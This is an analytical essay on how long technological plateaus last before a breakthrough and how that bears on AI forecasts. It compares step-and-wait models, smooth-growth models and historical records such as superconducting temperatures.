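# How Long Technological Plateaus Last Before a Breakthrough, and What This Implies for AI Forecasts

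## What counts as a plateau, and what counts as its end?

A technological plateau is a period in which the best performance of a technology stops rising, or rises very little, after years of improvement. American farm tractors, for example, improved through decades of hard competition, but by the 1940s their fuel efficiency, mechanical efficiency and power for a given weight had nearly stopped improving, according to Cantley and Sahal's *Who Learns What?* (1980). Improvement resumed after farmers adopted the three-point hitch, a new way of coupling implements to the tractor. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists 18 plateaus that lasted from 5 to 53 years.

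The length of plateaus matters to anyone who forecasts artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster who extends a rising trend assumes that no long plateau will interrupt it, and one who expects progress to stall still has to say for how long. Past technologies can help put numbers on both guesses, but only if we can say when a plateau starts and ends, which depends a good deal on the rule we use.

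### The terms, and an invented example

A metric is the quantity by which people measure a technology's performance, such as bits per square inch of disk or the error rate of a speech recogniser. The frontier is the best value of the metric that any system has reached by a given date, so it never gets worse, even if the record-holding system is retired. A plateau is a period in which the frontier does not improve, or improves by less than a stated threshold. A breakthrough is the improvement above that threshold that ends the plateau. Only the size of the improvement matters, so a routine engineering change can be a breakthrough, and a celebrated discovery is not one unless it improves the frontier enough. A step is any improvement in the frontier, however small, and a wait is the time between two steps.

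Suppose that a frontier takes these values over nine successive years (the numbers are invented):

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 100 | 100 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 180 |

If any gain counts, the frontier steps up in years 2, 5 and 8, after waits of 2, 3 and 3 years. If only gains of at least 10% count, the rises to 103 and 104 are part of the plateau, which lasts 8 years and ends with the jump to 180. From the same table, one reader would report an average of less than three years between advances, and another would report eight years.

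A percentage threshold also needs a starting point. If a technology gains 3% every year, a rule that requires a 10% gain over the previous year would place it on a permanent plateau. Measured from the start of the supposed plateau, the same gains pass 10% in the fourth year. The result also depends on which metric is used. When a classifier's accuracy goes from 98% to 99%, accuracy rises by about 1% and the error rate halves, so the change passes a 10% threshold only if progress is measured by error rate.

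Records often end while a plateau is still running. Someone looking at the series above in year 7 would know, under the 10% rule, that the plateau had lasted at least 7 years, but not whether it would last one more year or fifty. Statisticians call an unfinished plateau like this "censored", meaning that only its minimum length is known. Leaving such cases out makes plateaus look shorter than they are, because the long ones are the most likely to be still running. Treating them as if they ended when the records did has the same effect. Statisticians handle this problem with methods called survival analysis.

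A base rate is how often, or after how long, something has happened in similar past cases, and those cases make up the reference class. For plateaus, the most useful base rate is the hazard rate, the chance that an ongoing plateau ends within the next year. If 40 technologies are on a plateau at the start of a year and 2 of them break out by the end of it, the hazard rate for that year is 5%. If the rate stayed at 5%, plateaus would last about 20 years on average, and roughly half would end within 14 years. The onset rate is the chance that a technology now improving enters a plateau within the next year. A forecast for a technology that is still improving needs both rates, because the hazard rate applies only once a plateau has begun.

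### Whose frontier?

People who compile records of a technology's performance have to decide which systems are eligible. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers technologies in six markets, from lamps to car batteries, and counts as a step any improvement, "however small", in the best product on sale. Sood and colleagues name production constraints, agreements among competitors, and regulation as reasons the best product on sale can stop improving. These have little to do with what engineers can build, so a laboratory record for the same technology might keep improving throughout.

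The sources also have gaps. Where a year was missing, the researchers recorded it as flat if a later source confirmed that performance had not changed. If the later source showed a change, they left out the intervening years. They ended up with 804 of a possible 901 technology-years. The procedure is sensible, but it makes a flat year somewhat more likely to enter the data than a year of change.

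Tractors show how much the choice of series can change the measured length of a plateau. AI Impacts reads the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors, taken from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book, as flat from 1940 until the data end in 1970, a 30-year plateau with no observed end. Cantley and Sahal treat the standstill of the 1940s as only an interlude. The two accounts need not conflict, because an average over many tractors doesn't track the frontier, and the hitch improved the tractor's overall capability, which fuel efficiency may hardly reflect. But the two series would give different base rates, even though Sahal had a hand in both.

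Sometimes one metric improves at the expense of another. British utilities ordered power-station units of 30 and 60 megawatts until 1950 and of 660 megawatts by 1966, which is very fast progress if the metric is size. Measured by reliability, though, larger units were hardly an advance. In industry figures for 1964 to 1973 that Cantley and Sahal reproduce, fossil-fuelled units of 60 to 89 megawatts were available 91.7% of the time and those of 600 megawatts or more only 72.9%.

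### Lost funding and slow adoption

People use "stagnation" to describe a field that has lost money and attention, as in the periods that historians of AI call "AI winters", as well as one whose frontier is flat. These conditions don't always occur together. A small group can keep breaking records with little money, and the frontier can stay flat even in a well-funded field.

Slow adoption of a technology that already works is also different from a plateau. *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion* (Lyneis, 1993) separates curves of price and performance from diffusion curves, which track sales. Lead users buy first, and more people follow as the price drops and the product improves. Sales finally slow because only laggards are left, though the product may still be improving. A technology can also still be spreading when its frontier has not moved for decades. Only a flat frontier fits the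 definition of a plateau. Lost funding and slow adoption may help cause a plateau or follow from one, but their dates can be quite different from those of the plateau.

### S-curves and guideposts

The commonest account of why a frontier goes flat is the S-curve, which management writers associate with Richard Foster's work of 1986. Sood and colleagues summarise it as follows. Performance rises slowly at first, because engineers have not yet mastered the new technology. Once they clear the early bottlenecks, it rises fast, and the success draws in researchers and money. Eventually it slows again, either because the technology reaches its limits of scale or because firms begin to invest in alternatives. One usual formula is the logistic curve,

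P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where P is performance at time t, L the ceiling, k the speed of the rise and m the date at which performance reaches half of L. The ceiling interacts with the threshold. Once a design stands at 91% of L, no further gain of 10% is possible on it, however long its makers persist.

A single S-curve therefore ends in a permanent plateau. The frontier rises again only when a second technology with a higher ceiling overtakes the first. The second technology usually starts out worse, so the frontier stays flat while it improves, and much of the work behind a breakthrough can happen during the plateau without changing the metric. The new technology may also compete on a different measure. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution, for example, while liquid-crystal monitors offered compactness.

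Sahal's own explanation is based on what he called technological guideposts. TheoryHub's *Technological guidepost* credits him with defining a guidepost as the basic design of an innovation that charts the course of later innovation. According to AI Impacts, a few essential features of the design stay fixed while engineers add many small improvements. Progress stops when they have reached the best version of that design, and it restarts when somebody introduces a new one. In *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985), Sahal pictured the guideposts as sources in the mountains and the "innovation avenues" as valleys that widen below them. *Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System* (2010), which describes this landscape, cautions that one can identify emerging guideposts only in hindsight, which matters for forecasting.

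Cantley and Sahal attribute the plateau in tractor design to complexity. Makers kept modifying an essentially unchanged machine until its internal structure became too intricate to improve, and the hitch helped because it let them simplify the overall form. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) reach a similar conclusion with a model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. They divide a technology into n components, each of which interacts with d − 1 others. Changing one component affects those connected to it, so a saving in one place is easily lost in another, and more connected designs improve more slowly. In the model, cost falls as a power of cumulative output, y^(−α), and the exponent α shrinks as the design grows more complex.

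Such a curve slows down without ever stopping. With an exponent of about 0.15, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by roughly 10%. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative output after year 1 doubles by year 2, then again by years 4, 8 and 16, so successive savings of 10% take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. The process is the same throughout, but an observer with a 10% rule would say that the technology had entered a plateau.

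Robert Ayres, then at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, put more weight on what happens outside the design. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), he described a technology's life as running from a breakthrough, which opens up new opportunities, to the next major barrier. Research yields large gains at first, then smaller ones as those opportunities are used up. The barrier often lies in another field. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that accurate navigation required a clock that a ship's motion would not upset. The eventual solution was a spring-wound chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make before Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s, and more effort by clockmakers would not have removed that obstacle.

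Ayres used such cases to object to a model by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which the chance of a successful innovation depends on research spending and hardly at all on past history. If that were so, he argued, progress would be much smoother than it is.

### Other causes

Some limits are physical. AI Impacts gives the examples of a transistor the size of one atom and the Carnot efficiency, which is the largest share of heat that an engine working between two given temperatures can turn into work. Engineers can sometimes move such a limit by changing the conditions (a hotter boiler raises the Carnot efficiency), but they cannot pass it. A limit can also come from the metric. No system can score above 100% on a test, so a flat frontier at that level means that the test can no longer measure improvement, and the technology may still be improving as fast as before.

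Limits of scale are less absolute. A machine's surface area grows with the square of its length and its volume with the cube, so a larger copy of a working machine may not work. Cantley and Sahal call this an internal limit. External limits come from the machine's surroundings. Power-station rotors, for example, met a limit because the transport system could not carry a single load above 160 tons from factory to site. Assembling them on site got round this, but took longer and somewhat reduced quality. High-voltage power lines met a series of limits. Lightning governed the design of insulation below 345 kilovolts, and switching surges did so at 500. Audible noise became the problem at 765 kilovolts and electrostatic induction at 1,100. Up to that point, engineers had found a solution each time that kept the larger line worth building.

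In other cases, improvement remains possible but people stop paying for it. AI Impacts points out that falling fuel prices weaken the incentive to build a more economical tractor. *Technology Evolution* (2012) reaches a related result in a computer simulation of buyers with different needs, where each gain in performance is worth less to them than the last and firms adjust what they work on accordingly. Research effort can also go elsewhere. Several of the data series that AI Impacts collected plateau during the Second World War, when governments and firms turned to other priorities. AI Impacts also lists regulation among its possible explanations, but it does not test which of them accounts for which plateau.

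### Why the cause matters for a reference class

The two candidate explanations for the tractor plateau lead to different forecasts. If cheap fuel held efficiency down, a forecaster should watch the price of oil, and the relevant past cases are technologies whose buyers lost interest in improvements. If the design was exhausted, the relevant cases are other exhausted designs, and fuel prices are of little use. A plateau caused by a war will probably end some time after the war does. At a true physical limit, the hazard rate is zero for as long as the conditions hold. An average across a reference class that includes all of these may describe none of them well.

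Sorting plateaus by cause is therefore attractive, but it has drawbacks. Each class contains few cases, and forecasters can usually find a class that supports the view they already hold. More seriously, the sorting often depends on knowing what happened after the plateau. An exhausted design looks the same on a chart as one that could still improve with better steel. If guideposts are visible only in hindsight, forecasters can't tell at the time whether a design has reached its last version or has only paused before the next one.

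Ayres was more optimistic than this about foresight. He thought technically informed people had foreseen the great majority of major opportunities, often while those opportunities were still out of reach. But Ayres (1988), in *Barriers and breakthroughs*, holds that although breakthroughs are not random events, their exact timing is very difficult to predict. If he was right, an engineer may know what is blocking a technology and still have little basis for predicting the date of a breakthrough except how long similar obstacles have lasted.

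## Does technology improve in steps or smoothly?

A base rate for the length of plateaus is useful only if technologies stand still between improvements, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Some hold that performance grows by a roughly constant percentage a year for as long as anyone measures it, and that most apparent jumps come from gaps in the data. Others hold that flat stretches broken by sudden gains are the normal pattern. If growth is smooth apart from noise, a forecaster should read a plateau as a run of below-average years, which can end without any particular discovery.

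### Smooth growth

Christopher Magee and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have done much of the work behind the smooth view. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, write performance as

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(k(t − t₀)),

where Q₀ is performance at the starting date t₀ and k is the yearly rate of improvement. They treat k as different for each technology but roughly constant within it. Their unit is the "domain", a set of devices that serve one function and draw on one body of knowledge, such as magnetic storage or light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put the rates for the domains then on record at between 3% and 65% a year.

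Basnet and Magee argue that improvement compounds because inventors work largely by carrying ideas over from one problem to another. The Wright brothers, for instance, saw that a pilot, like a cyclist, has to keep controlling the machine, and they took the idea of steering with the wing tips from birds. Each idea that works can be used in later combinations, so a larger stock of ideas produces more new ones. Rates of improvement differ between domains partly because of the interactions between components that McNerney and colleagues modelled, and partly because performance responds differently to changes in dimensions such as size. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors also depend on science for a continuing supply of new basic ideas to combine, so even this explanation of smooth growth allows for a plateau much like those Ayres attributed to barriers in neighbouring fields.

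Responding to jumps that other researchers have reported, Park and Magee (2016) argue in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that a large gain between two data points is unsurprising in a fast-moving domain when many points in between may be missing. They know of no statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. If performance improves 65% a year, it rises more than sevenfold in four years, so a chart that lacks those years will show a leap. At 3% a year, it rises less than 13% over the same period. Missing data can therefore explain jumps in fast technologies much better than in slow ones.

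Missing data can also make progress look smoother than it was. If a frontier stays flat for four years and triples in the fifth, readings taken five years apart will be the same as if it had grown by about 25% a year throughout. A good fit to an exponential curve over a century doesn't show that progress was smooth either, because fairly regular steps would also fit the curve.

Singh and colleagues favour a version of the smooth view that allows for a good deal of unevenness. They rely on a 2016 analysis by Farmer and Lafond, which describes long-run progress as a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk, each year's growth is the average rate plus a chance deviation, and the deviations accumulate. Suppose that growth averages 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (invented numbers), and that the deviations are independent and follow a bell curve. About three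 years in ten will then bring no gain, and about 13% of five-year stretches will end with the technology no better than it was at the start. These plateaus arise purely by chance. Nothing in the process makes up the lost ground, so growth resumes at its usual rate from a level below the old trend line.

Singh and colleagues also discount the flattening at the top of S-curves. They cite Clayton Christensen's 1992 finding that the flattening in his data was specific to individual firms, and Rebecca Henderson's 1995 finding that a slowdown in optical lithography, the technique for printing circuits on chips, did not last. These are good arguments against permanent ceilings but not against plateaus, since a slowdown that ends after some years belongs in a table of plateau lengths.

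The evidence may also not be representative of technology as a whole. Researchers can measure a growth rate only where someone recorded performance over a long period, and hardly anyone has done so for software or clinical medicine. Singh and colleagues count reliable measurements for just over 30 domains, which together hold less than 15% of US patents. They estimate rates for 1,757 domains, from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, using the position of each domain's patents in the citation network. Their method assumes steady growth, so the estimates cannot test whether growth is steady. People may also be more likely to keep records of technologies that keep improving, which would leave stalled ones out of the sample.

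### Flat stretches and jumps

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that technology improves in steps, with long periods of small improvements broken by discontinuities that either build on existing firms' skills or make those skills worthless. Their 1990 study followed cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, each until about 1980. A discontinuity opened an "era of ferment" that lasted until one design became dominant. Most of the technical progress they observed came in these eras. The design that brought the discontinuity never became the dominant one, and the dominant design lagged behind the best performance of its day.

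The study finds that most of the progress came in certain periods, but it doesn't show that the frontier was flat in the others. Small improvements continued under the dominant design, and whether such a period counts as a plateau depends on the threshold. Park and Magee's objection about missing data is aimed at these industries, among others. It is stronger for minicomputers than for cement, because cement technology changes slowly.

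Marketing professors Sood and Tellis make the stronger claim that technologies improve sporadically, often going through periods of no improvement before a spurt. In their example, gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years after they entered the market. A substantial improvement after almost 20 years then put gas discharge back in front. Sood and Tellis had published a method in 2005 for reconstructing such histories from technical journals, company timelines, museum records and similar sources. They later built a forecasting model on such records with Gareth James and Ji Zhu.

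### The Step And Wait model

The Step And Wait model treats every technology's performance as constant between steps. Sood and colleagues fitted it to data from their six markets, which cover 25 technologies. In each market they chose the measure on which products mainly compete, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They divided each value by the technology's first-year performance so that they could compare lamps with printers, and then took logarithms. The technologies are about as narrow as Magee's domains (both lines of work include LEDs, fuel cells and magnetic storage), so a difference in breadth alone does not explain why the two sides disagree.

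One part of the model covers the waits and another the size of the steps. The wait before a technology's jth step follows a gamma distribution,

T_j ~ Gamma(K, θ · c_(j−1)),

which has a mean of K · θ · c_(j−1). The gamma is a flexible distribution for positive quantities, and its simplest form, with K = 1, corresponds to a constant hazard rate. K is the same for all technologies. θ belongs to one technology and reflects how long it typically waits. The factor c depends on circumstances at the time of the previous step, such as the number of competing technologies. It has the form

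c = exp(sJ + γ₁X₁ + … + γ_pX_p),

where J is the size of the previous step, the Xs are the circumstances (statisticians call them covariates), and s and the γs are coefficients that the researchers estimate. Because c is an exponential, each covariate multiplies the expected wait by some factor. A positive coefficient lengthens the wait and a negative one shortens it. The part for step sizes has the same form, with its own constants, and includes the length of the wait before the step.

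Most technologies have taken few steps, so an average of one technology's own waits would be a poor guide to its next. The model gets round this by assuming that the values of 1/θ for different technologies come from a common gamma distribution, with parameters a and b. After n steps, the expected next wait is

E(next wait) = K · c_n · (1/b + Σ T_j / c_(j−1)) / (Kn + a − 1).

If we set every c to 1, this rearranges into a weighted average:

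The expected next wait is a weighted average of the technology's own average wait, with weight w = Kn / (Kn + a − 1), and the expected wait of a new technology, with weight 1 − w.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that K = 1, a = 4 and the forecast wait for a technology with no history is four years. For a technology that has taken three steps, at intervals averaging ten years, the forecast is seven years, because its own record and the general experience of technologies then get equal weight. After twelve such steps, the forecast is 8.8 years. A forecaster who uses a reference class also has to weigh the case at hand against the class, and here the data determine the weights.

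### How long the waits were

The table gives the average wait the model predicts for each technology. Sood and colleagues list the printers under "data transfer" and the cables under "desktop printer". These labels seem to be swapped, so the table corrects them.

| Market | Metric | Mean wait between steps, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Lumens per watt | LED 3.6; microwave electrodeless 7.0; arc discharge 10.1; gas discharge 14.0; incandescent 19.7 |
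| Computer storage | Bytes per square inch | Magnetic 1.25; holographic 4.1; magneto-optical 4.5; semiconductor 5.0; optical 10.8 |
| Monitors | Pixels per square inch | Liquid crystal (LCD) 3.3; cathode-ray tube 3.6; plasma 4.1; liquid crystal on silicon 4.5; organic LED 5.1 |
| Printers | Dots per square inch | Inkjet 2.2; thermal 3.4; dot matrix 5.0; laser 5.2 |
| Data transfer | Megabits per second | Fibre optics 1.9; wireless 2.7; copper or aluminium 5.2 |
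| Car batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | Fuel cell 2.6; galvanic cell 5.7; flow cell 7.6 |

The mean waits range from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 for incandescent lamps, with a median of about 4.5. Only optical storage and the three oldest kinds of lamp have means above eight years. The mean of 10.1 years for arc-discharge lamps fits poorly with Sood and Tellis's remark that these lamps improved every few years, perhaps because the remark refers to the years soon after the lamps entered the market.

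A long wait does not always mean slow progress. Optical storage had a wait of nearly 11 years, but its average step multiplied capacity by about 3.6, so over the long run it improved a little faster than LEDs, which gained about 40% every 3.6 years. Across the 25 technologies, though, longer waits tended to go with smaller steps (correlation −0.32). The incandescent lamp had the longest wait and gained only about 12% when a step came. This comparison gives little support to the idea that a long plateau leads to a large breakthrough.

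Within a single technology, the relationship between the length of a wait and the size of a step is less clear. After controlling for other influences, Sood and colleagues find that a history of long waits is associated with somewhat larger steps. They also estimate how the latest wait affects the next step, but the row names in their results table do not match the equations, so the result could mean that a longer wait leads to either a larger step or a smaller one.

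All these waits are probably too short because, like any list of finished plateaus, they leave out the plateaus that had not yet ended. The formula that Sood and colleagues use to fit the model, given in their online appendix, multiplies the probabilities of the waits that ended in a step. It has no term for a wait that was still running when the data for a technology stopped. Each of the 25 technologies can have one such unfinished wait, which is a substantial part of the history of a technology with only a handful of steps.

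### The five-year forecast

To test the model, Sood and colleagues fitted it to all but the last five years of data, then compared its forecasts for those years, 2005 to 2009, with what happened. They did the same for several rival methods. For each technology they averaged the absolute gap between forecast and actual performance, and they report the median across technologies. Without covariates, the median error was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 to 0.31 for three kinds of S-shaped curve, and 0.45 for exponential growth. Simply assuming that performance would not change gave an error of 0.24, lower than every method except Step And Wait. Because the data are on a logarithmic scale, errors of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.45 mean the forecasts were off by about 22%, 27% and 57%.

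The forecast of "no change" performed well, which is fairly direct evidence of flat stretches. With a typical wait of four or five years, a technology takes about one step in a five-year test, and until that step comes, a forecast of no change is exactly right. Stronger evidence is that the median error of Step And Wait, with covariates, was zero in 2005 and 2006. Nobody forecasts the size of a step exactly, so at least half of the technologies must have stood still in those two years, which a technology following a smooth exponential would never do.

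The technologies were still improving. The error of the no-change forecast measures that progress, since it is the average distance by which performance rose above its starting point. Steady growth of about 8% a year would produce an error of 0.24 over five years. The test is evidence against extrapolating a long-run rate over a period about as long as one wait between steps. Over 20 years, a typical technology would take four or five steps, so the no-change forecast would be far too low and a fitted exponential might well do better. Sood and colleagues did not test horizons of that length.

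An assumption that every technology improves at the same rate doesn't explain the exponential's failure either, because each technology in the forecast test had its own rate. Sood and colleagues do show that popular laws with a fixed rate generalise badly. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double in their data, against 13 months under Kryder's law, a rule of thumb for hard disks. But Magee's group never claimed a common rate. Sood and colleagues even shifted the fitted curves to pass through the last known value, which is close to what a believer in random walks would do. A regression on year-to-year changes, perhaps the closest of the methods to a random walk with an average rate of growth, did no better, with a median error of 0.55 when covariates were included.

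With covariates, the error of Step And Wait fell to 0.13 and that of the exponential to 0.30. On a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, covariates raised Step And Wait's error from 5% to 7%, which was the same as the exponential's and slightly worse than the no-change forecast's 6%.

The results for single technologies matter more to anyone interested in breakthroughs. Step And Wait was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of the 25 technologies. On five of those ten, including optical storage and arc-discharge lamps, its error was zero to two decimal places, which means that the technology stood still and the model forecast no step. The model's error was above 0.8 on six technologies, and the plain exponential was more accurate on all six. For LEDs its error was 1.39, or a factor of about four, while the average LED step was only about 40%, so the model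 must have missed a surge. A median over technologies hides such misses because it doesn't depend on how wrong the worst forecasts are. The test therefore supports using the model to forecast standstills, but gives little evidence that it can predict when they will end.

### What went with shorter or longer waits

Technologies introduced later tended to have shorter waits between steps, and larger steps. Sood and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that recent technologies benefit from more researchers, better tools and laboratories, and more countries doing research. Growth rates are also higher for technologies introduced later, with a correlation of over 0.6. This is compatible with Magee's claim that each domain improves at a constant rate, since newer domains may start with higher rates.

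There are three reasons to discount the effect somewhat. The oldest technologies in the sample include the lamps, while most of the recent ones handle data, so age and market are hard to separate. The sample also omits unfinished waits, so a technology that appeared in 2002 can only show waits of seven years or less by 2009, however slow it turns out to be. Finally, the reported t-value for the effect on waits, about 247 in absolute value, is hard to believe when only 25 technologies supply the introduction dates.

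When more technologies competed, each tended to go longer between improvements and to improve in smaller steps. Sood and colleagues think this supports the theory that a market has limited money, researchers and laboratories in the short run, which more technologies then have to share. Competition may also make firms cautious, so that they cut costs instead of attempting risky improvements. The coefficient for waits is 0.42, which means that each additional competitor lengthens the expected wait by about half (e^0.42 ≈ 1.5) if the model uses a plain count of competitors. The rival theory, that competition spurs breakthroughs, predicted the opposite. But the result is for individual technologies. Five competing technologies that each improve less often may still, between them, raise the best performance in the market more often than one would.

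Technologies that had already taken many steps had shorter waits before the next one. Sood and colleagues suggest that firms working on such technologies share a goal. For 30 years, for example, makers of magnetic storage all tried to fit more data into each square inch. Firms compete to reach the goal and can draw on advances in related fields such as semiconductors. The order in which technologies entered a market had no clear effect on the length of the waits, though later entrants improved in smaller steps.

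In these estimates, the average length of a technology's past waits had almost no effect on the next one. The model had already used those waits to estimate each technology's own θ, so the coefficient measures only what their average adds to that estimate, not whether history is useful overall.

These findings don't show how a firm or government could shorten a wait. The data don't include research spending, which Sood and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

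### From steps to breakthroughs

A single technology can go longer without improving than the market as a whole. For example, LCD screens first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Both technologies raised the best resolution available in any monitor, so a long wait in one mattered only while the other was not improving either. The single-technology waits in the table are therefore longer than those a buyer of monitors or lamps would experience.

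A larger problem works in the other direction. Even a tiny improvement counts as a step, so these waits are shorter than waits for a breakthrough, and for some technologies much shorter. If a plateau ended only when performance doubled, the typical wait for copper and aluminium cables would stay at about five years, because their average step multiplied speed nearly twelvefold. Magnetic storage would need two average steps, or two and a half years. The incandescent lamp would need six or seven, which at its average pace would take between 118 and 138 years. Requiring a doubling raises the ratio of the longest mean wait to the shortest from about 16 to more than 40, and the median of 4.5 years, which counts any gain, does not measure the wait for a breakthrough.

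## How long have plateaus lasted outside computing?

The plateaus that AI Impacts collected in 2023 are mostly much longer than the waits between small steps. Jeffrey Heninger, the collection's main author, identified plateaus by eye on performance graphs. In eleven series he found 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, and 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years. The series were flat about 45% of the time.

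That share is probably too high for technology in general. Heninger wanted examples of progress stopping, so the list excludes technologies that improved without interruption. Three of the series come from Sahal's 1981 book. The other eight come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), whose researchers looked for sudden jumps in trends they thought might contain some. A trend with a long standstill and then a leap was therefore especially likely to be included. The collection gives some idea of how long plateaus last once they have begun, but it can't be used to estimate how often they begin.

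The lengths are also approximate. Heninger ran no statistical tests and stated no threshold, and half of his lengths are multiples of five years, which suggests that he read many dates off the graphs roughly. A reader looking for flat stretches by eye will miss most short ones, which is one reason his average is more than four times the median wait of 4.5 years in Sood and colleagues' data. In two of the 18 cases, both in particle accelerators, progress slowed but didn't stop. Five others, for tractors, locomotives and power plants, concern averages rather than frontiers.

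Heninger does not say what ended each plateau. The table's last column lists the event where it is clear from the history of the record, and a dash where it is not.

| Series | Start | Length in years | Finished? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm tractors, average fuel efficiency | 1940 | 30 | No, data end in 1970 | – |
| Locomotives, average pulling force | 1955 | 10 | Unclear, data end in 1967 | – |
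| Steam power plants, average efficiency | 1933 | 5 | Yes | – |
| Steam power plants, average efficiency | 1943 | 5 | Yes | – |
| Steam power plants, average efficiency | 1960 | 10 | No, data end in 1970 | – |
| Crewed altitude | 1935 | 16 | Yes | – |
| Crewed altitude | 1970 | 53 | Not by 2023 | Artemis II in 2026, if a gain of 1.6% counts |
| Land speed | 1909 | 12 | Yes | – |
| Land speed | 1939 | 24 | Yes | Jet-propelled cars |
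| Land speed | 1970 | 27 | Yes | The record runs of 1997 |
| Height of structures | 1963 | 46 | Yes | Burj Khalifa |
| Superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 | Yes | Sulfur hydride under extreme pressure |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1935 | 5 (slowdown) | Yes | – |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1960 | 20 (slowdown) | Yes | – |
| Light intensity | 1943 | 17 | Yes | The laser |
| Light intensity | 1976 | 19 | Yes | More intense lasers |
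| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | 1985 | 5 | Yes | – |
| Bridge span | 1937 | 45 | Yes | – |

The Second World War may have helped cause the five plateaus that began between 1937 and 1943, but only one of them, in steam plants, ended within a few years of the war's end. In Heninger's reading, the plateau in bridge spans lasted until about 1982, so the war can explain at most the first part of it.

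The longest entry, the record for human distance from Earth, has changed since 2023. On 6 April 2026, four astronauts on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon, passed the 248,655 miles that Apollo 13 had reached in 1970. NASA (2026) expected them to reach about 252,756 miles. The plateau lasted 56 years if any gain counts, but it continues if a gain must be at least 2%. Heninger's practice doesn't settle which threshold to use, though he seems to have tolerated small gains elsewhere. He counts 1939 to 1963 as a plateau in the land speed record, although the record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet cars arrived. Crewed flights to the Moon all turn back at about the same distance, so a 10% gain in the distance record would require a journey to somewhere else.

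### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature, which physicists have been trying to raise since they discovered the effect in 1911. Mercury, the first known superconductor, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts progress up to 1986 at 0.41 K a year. Many physicists thought that BCS theory, the standard theory of superconductivity, limited the critical temperature to about 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at 35 K, and related materials, the cuprates, reached 93 K and then 105 K in 1987. By 1988 the record was around 125 K (Grace, 2020).

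Heninger's plateau lasts 27 years, from 1988 to 2015. *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures* (Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues, 2015) reported a critical temperature of 203 K in hydrogen sulfide squeezed between two diamonds to roughly 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. Two smaller advances came in between. A cuprate containing mercury reached 133 K at ordinary pressure in 1993, and a 1994 paper reported 164 K in cuprates of this kind under high pressure. If the 2015 record counts despite the pressure, the 164 K record should too, which shortens the plateau to 21 years. Excluding records under pressure would mean the plateau needs a different end.

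The record superconducting transition temperature at ordinary pressure stayed at 133 K for 33 years. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Ching-Wu Chu, Liangzi Deng and their team at the University of Houston have now reached 151 K. They put a mercury cuprate under 10 to 30 gigapascals (100,000 to 300,000 atmospheres), cooled it to 4.2 K and quickly removed the pressure, so that the material kept the state it had taken on while compressed. The samples were only 50 to 80 thousandths of a millimetre across. The new state lasted at least three days at 77 K, but its transition temperature fell once the team warmed it above 200 K, so the material would deteriorate at room temperature. An engineer who wants a superconducting power cable could therefore reasonably treat the plateau as ongoing.

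| Rule | Plateau | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Heninger's reading by eye | 1988 to 2015 | 27 |
| Any pressure, any gain | 1994 to 2015 | 21 |
| Any pressure, gain of at least 10% | 1988 to 1994, then 1994 to 2015 | 6, then 21 |
| Ordinary pressure, any gain | 1993 to 2026 | 33 |
| Ordinary pressure, gain of at least 10% | 1988 to 2026 | 38 |
| Ordinary pressure, and stable at room temperature | 1993 onwards | At least 33 |

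These rules are all defensible, but they give lengths from 6 to 38 years for what most people would call the same standstill. Heninger's figure falls in the middle, but no single rule in the table produces it, because he counts records set under pressure when he dates the end of the plateau but leaves out the 1994 one when he dates the start.

The work that led to the 2015 record began long before the plateau did. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed that hydrogen, if compressed into a metal, would superconduct at high temperatures because its atoms are light. In 2004 he extended the idea to compounds rich in hydrogen, which need less pressure. Calculations then predicted critical temperatures of 50 to 235 K for many such compounds, but by 2015 experimenters had seen only about 17 K. This line of work did not raise the record until 2015, 47 years after Ashcroft's first proposal. Drozdov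 and colleagues chose hydrogen sulfide partly because it is easy to handle, and they expected a critical temperature of about 80 K. The temperature they measured was much higher, most likely because the compound broke down under pressure and formed another with more hydrogen.

The result also fits BCS theory, which many had taken to rule out superconductivity above 30 K. Drozdov and colleagues point out that the theory sets no apparent limit on the critical temperature. A forecaster in 1985 would have had respectable authority for classing superconductors as a technology at a physical limit, but the record critical temperature more than tripled within two years.

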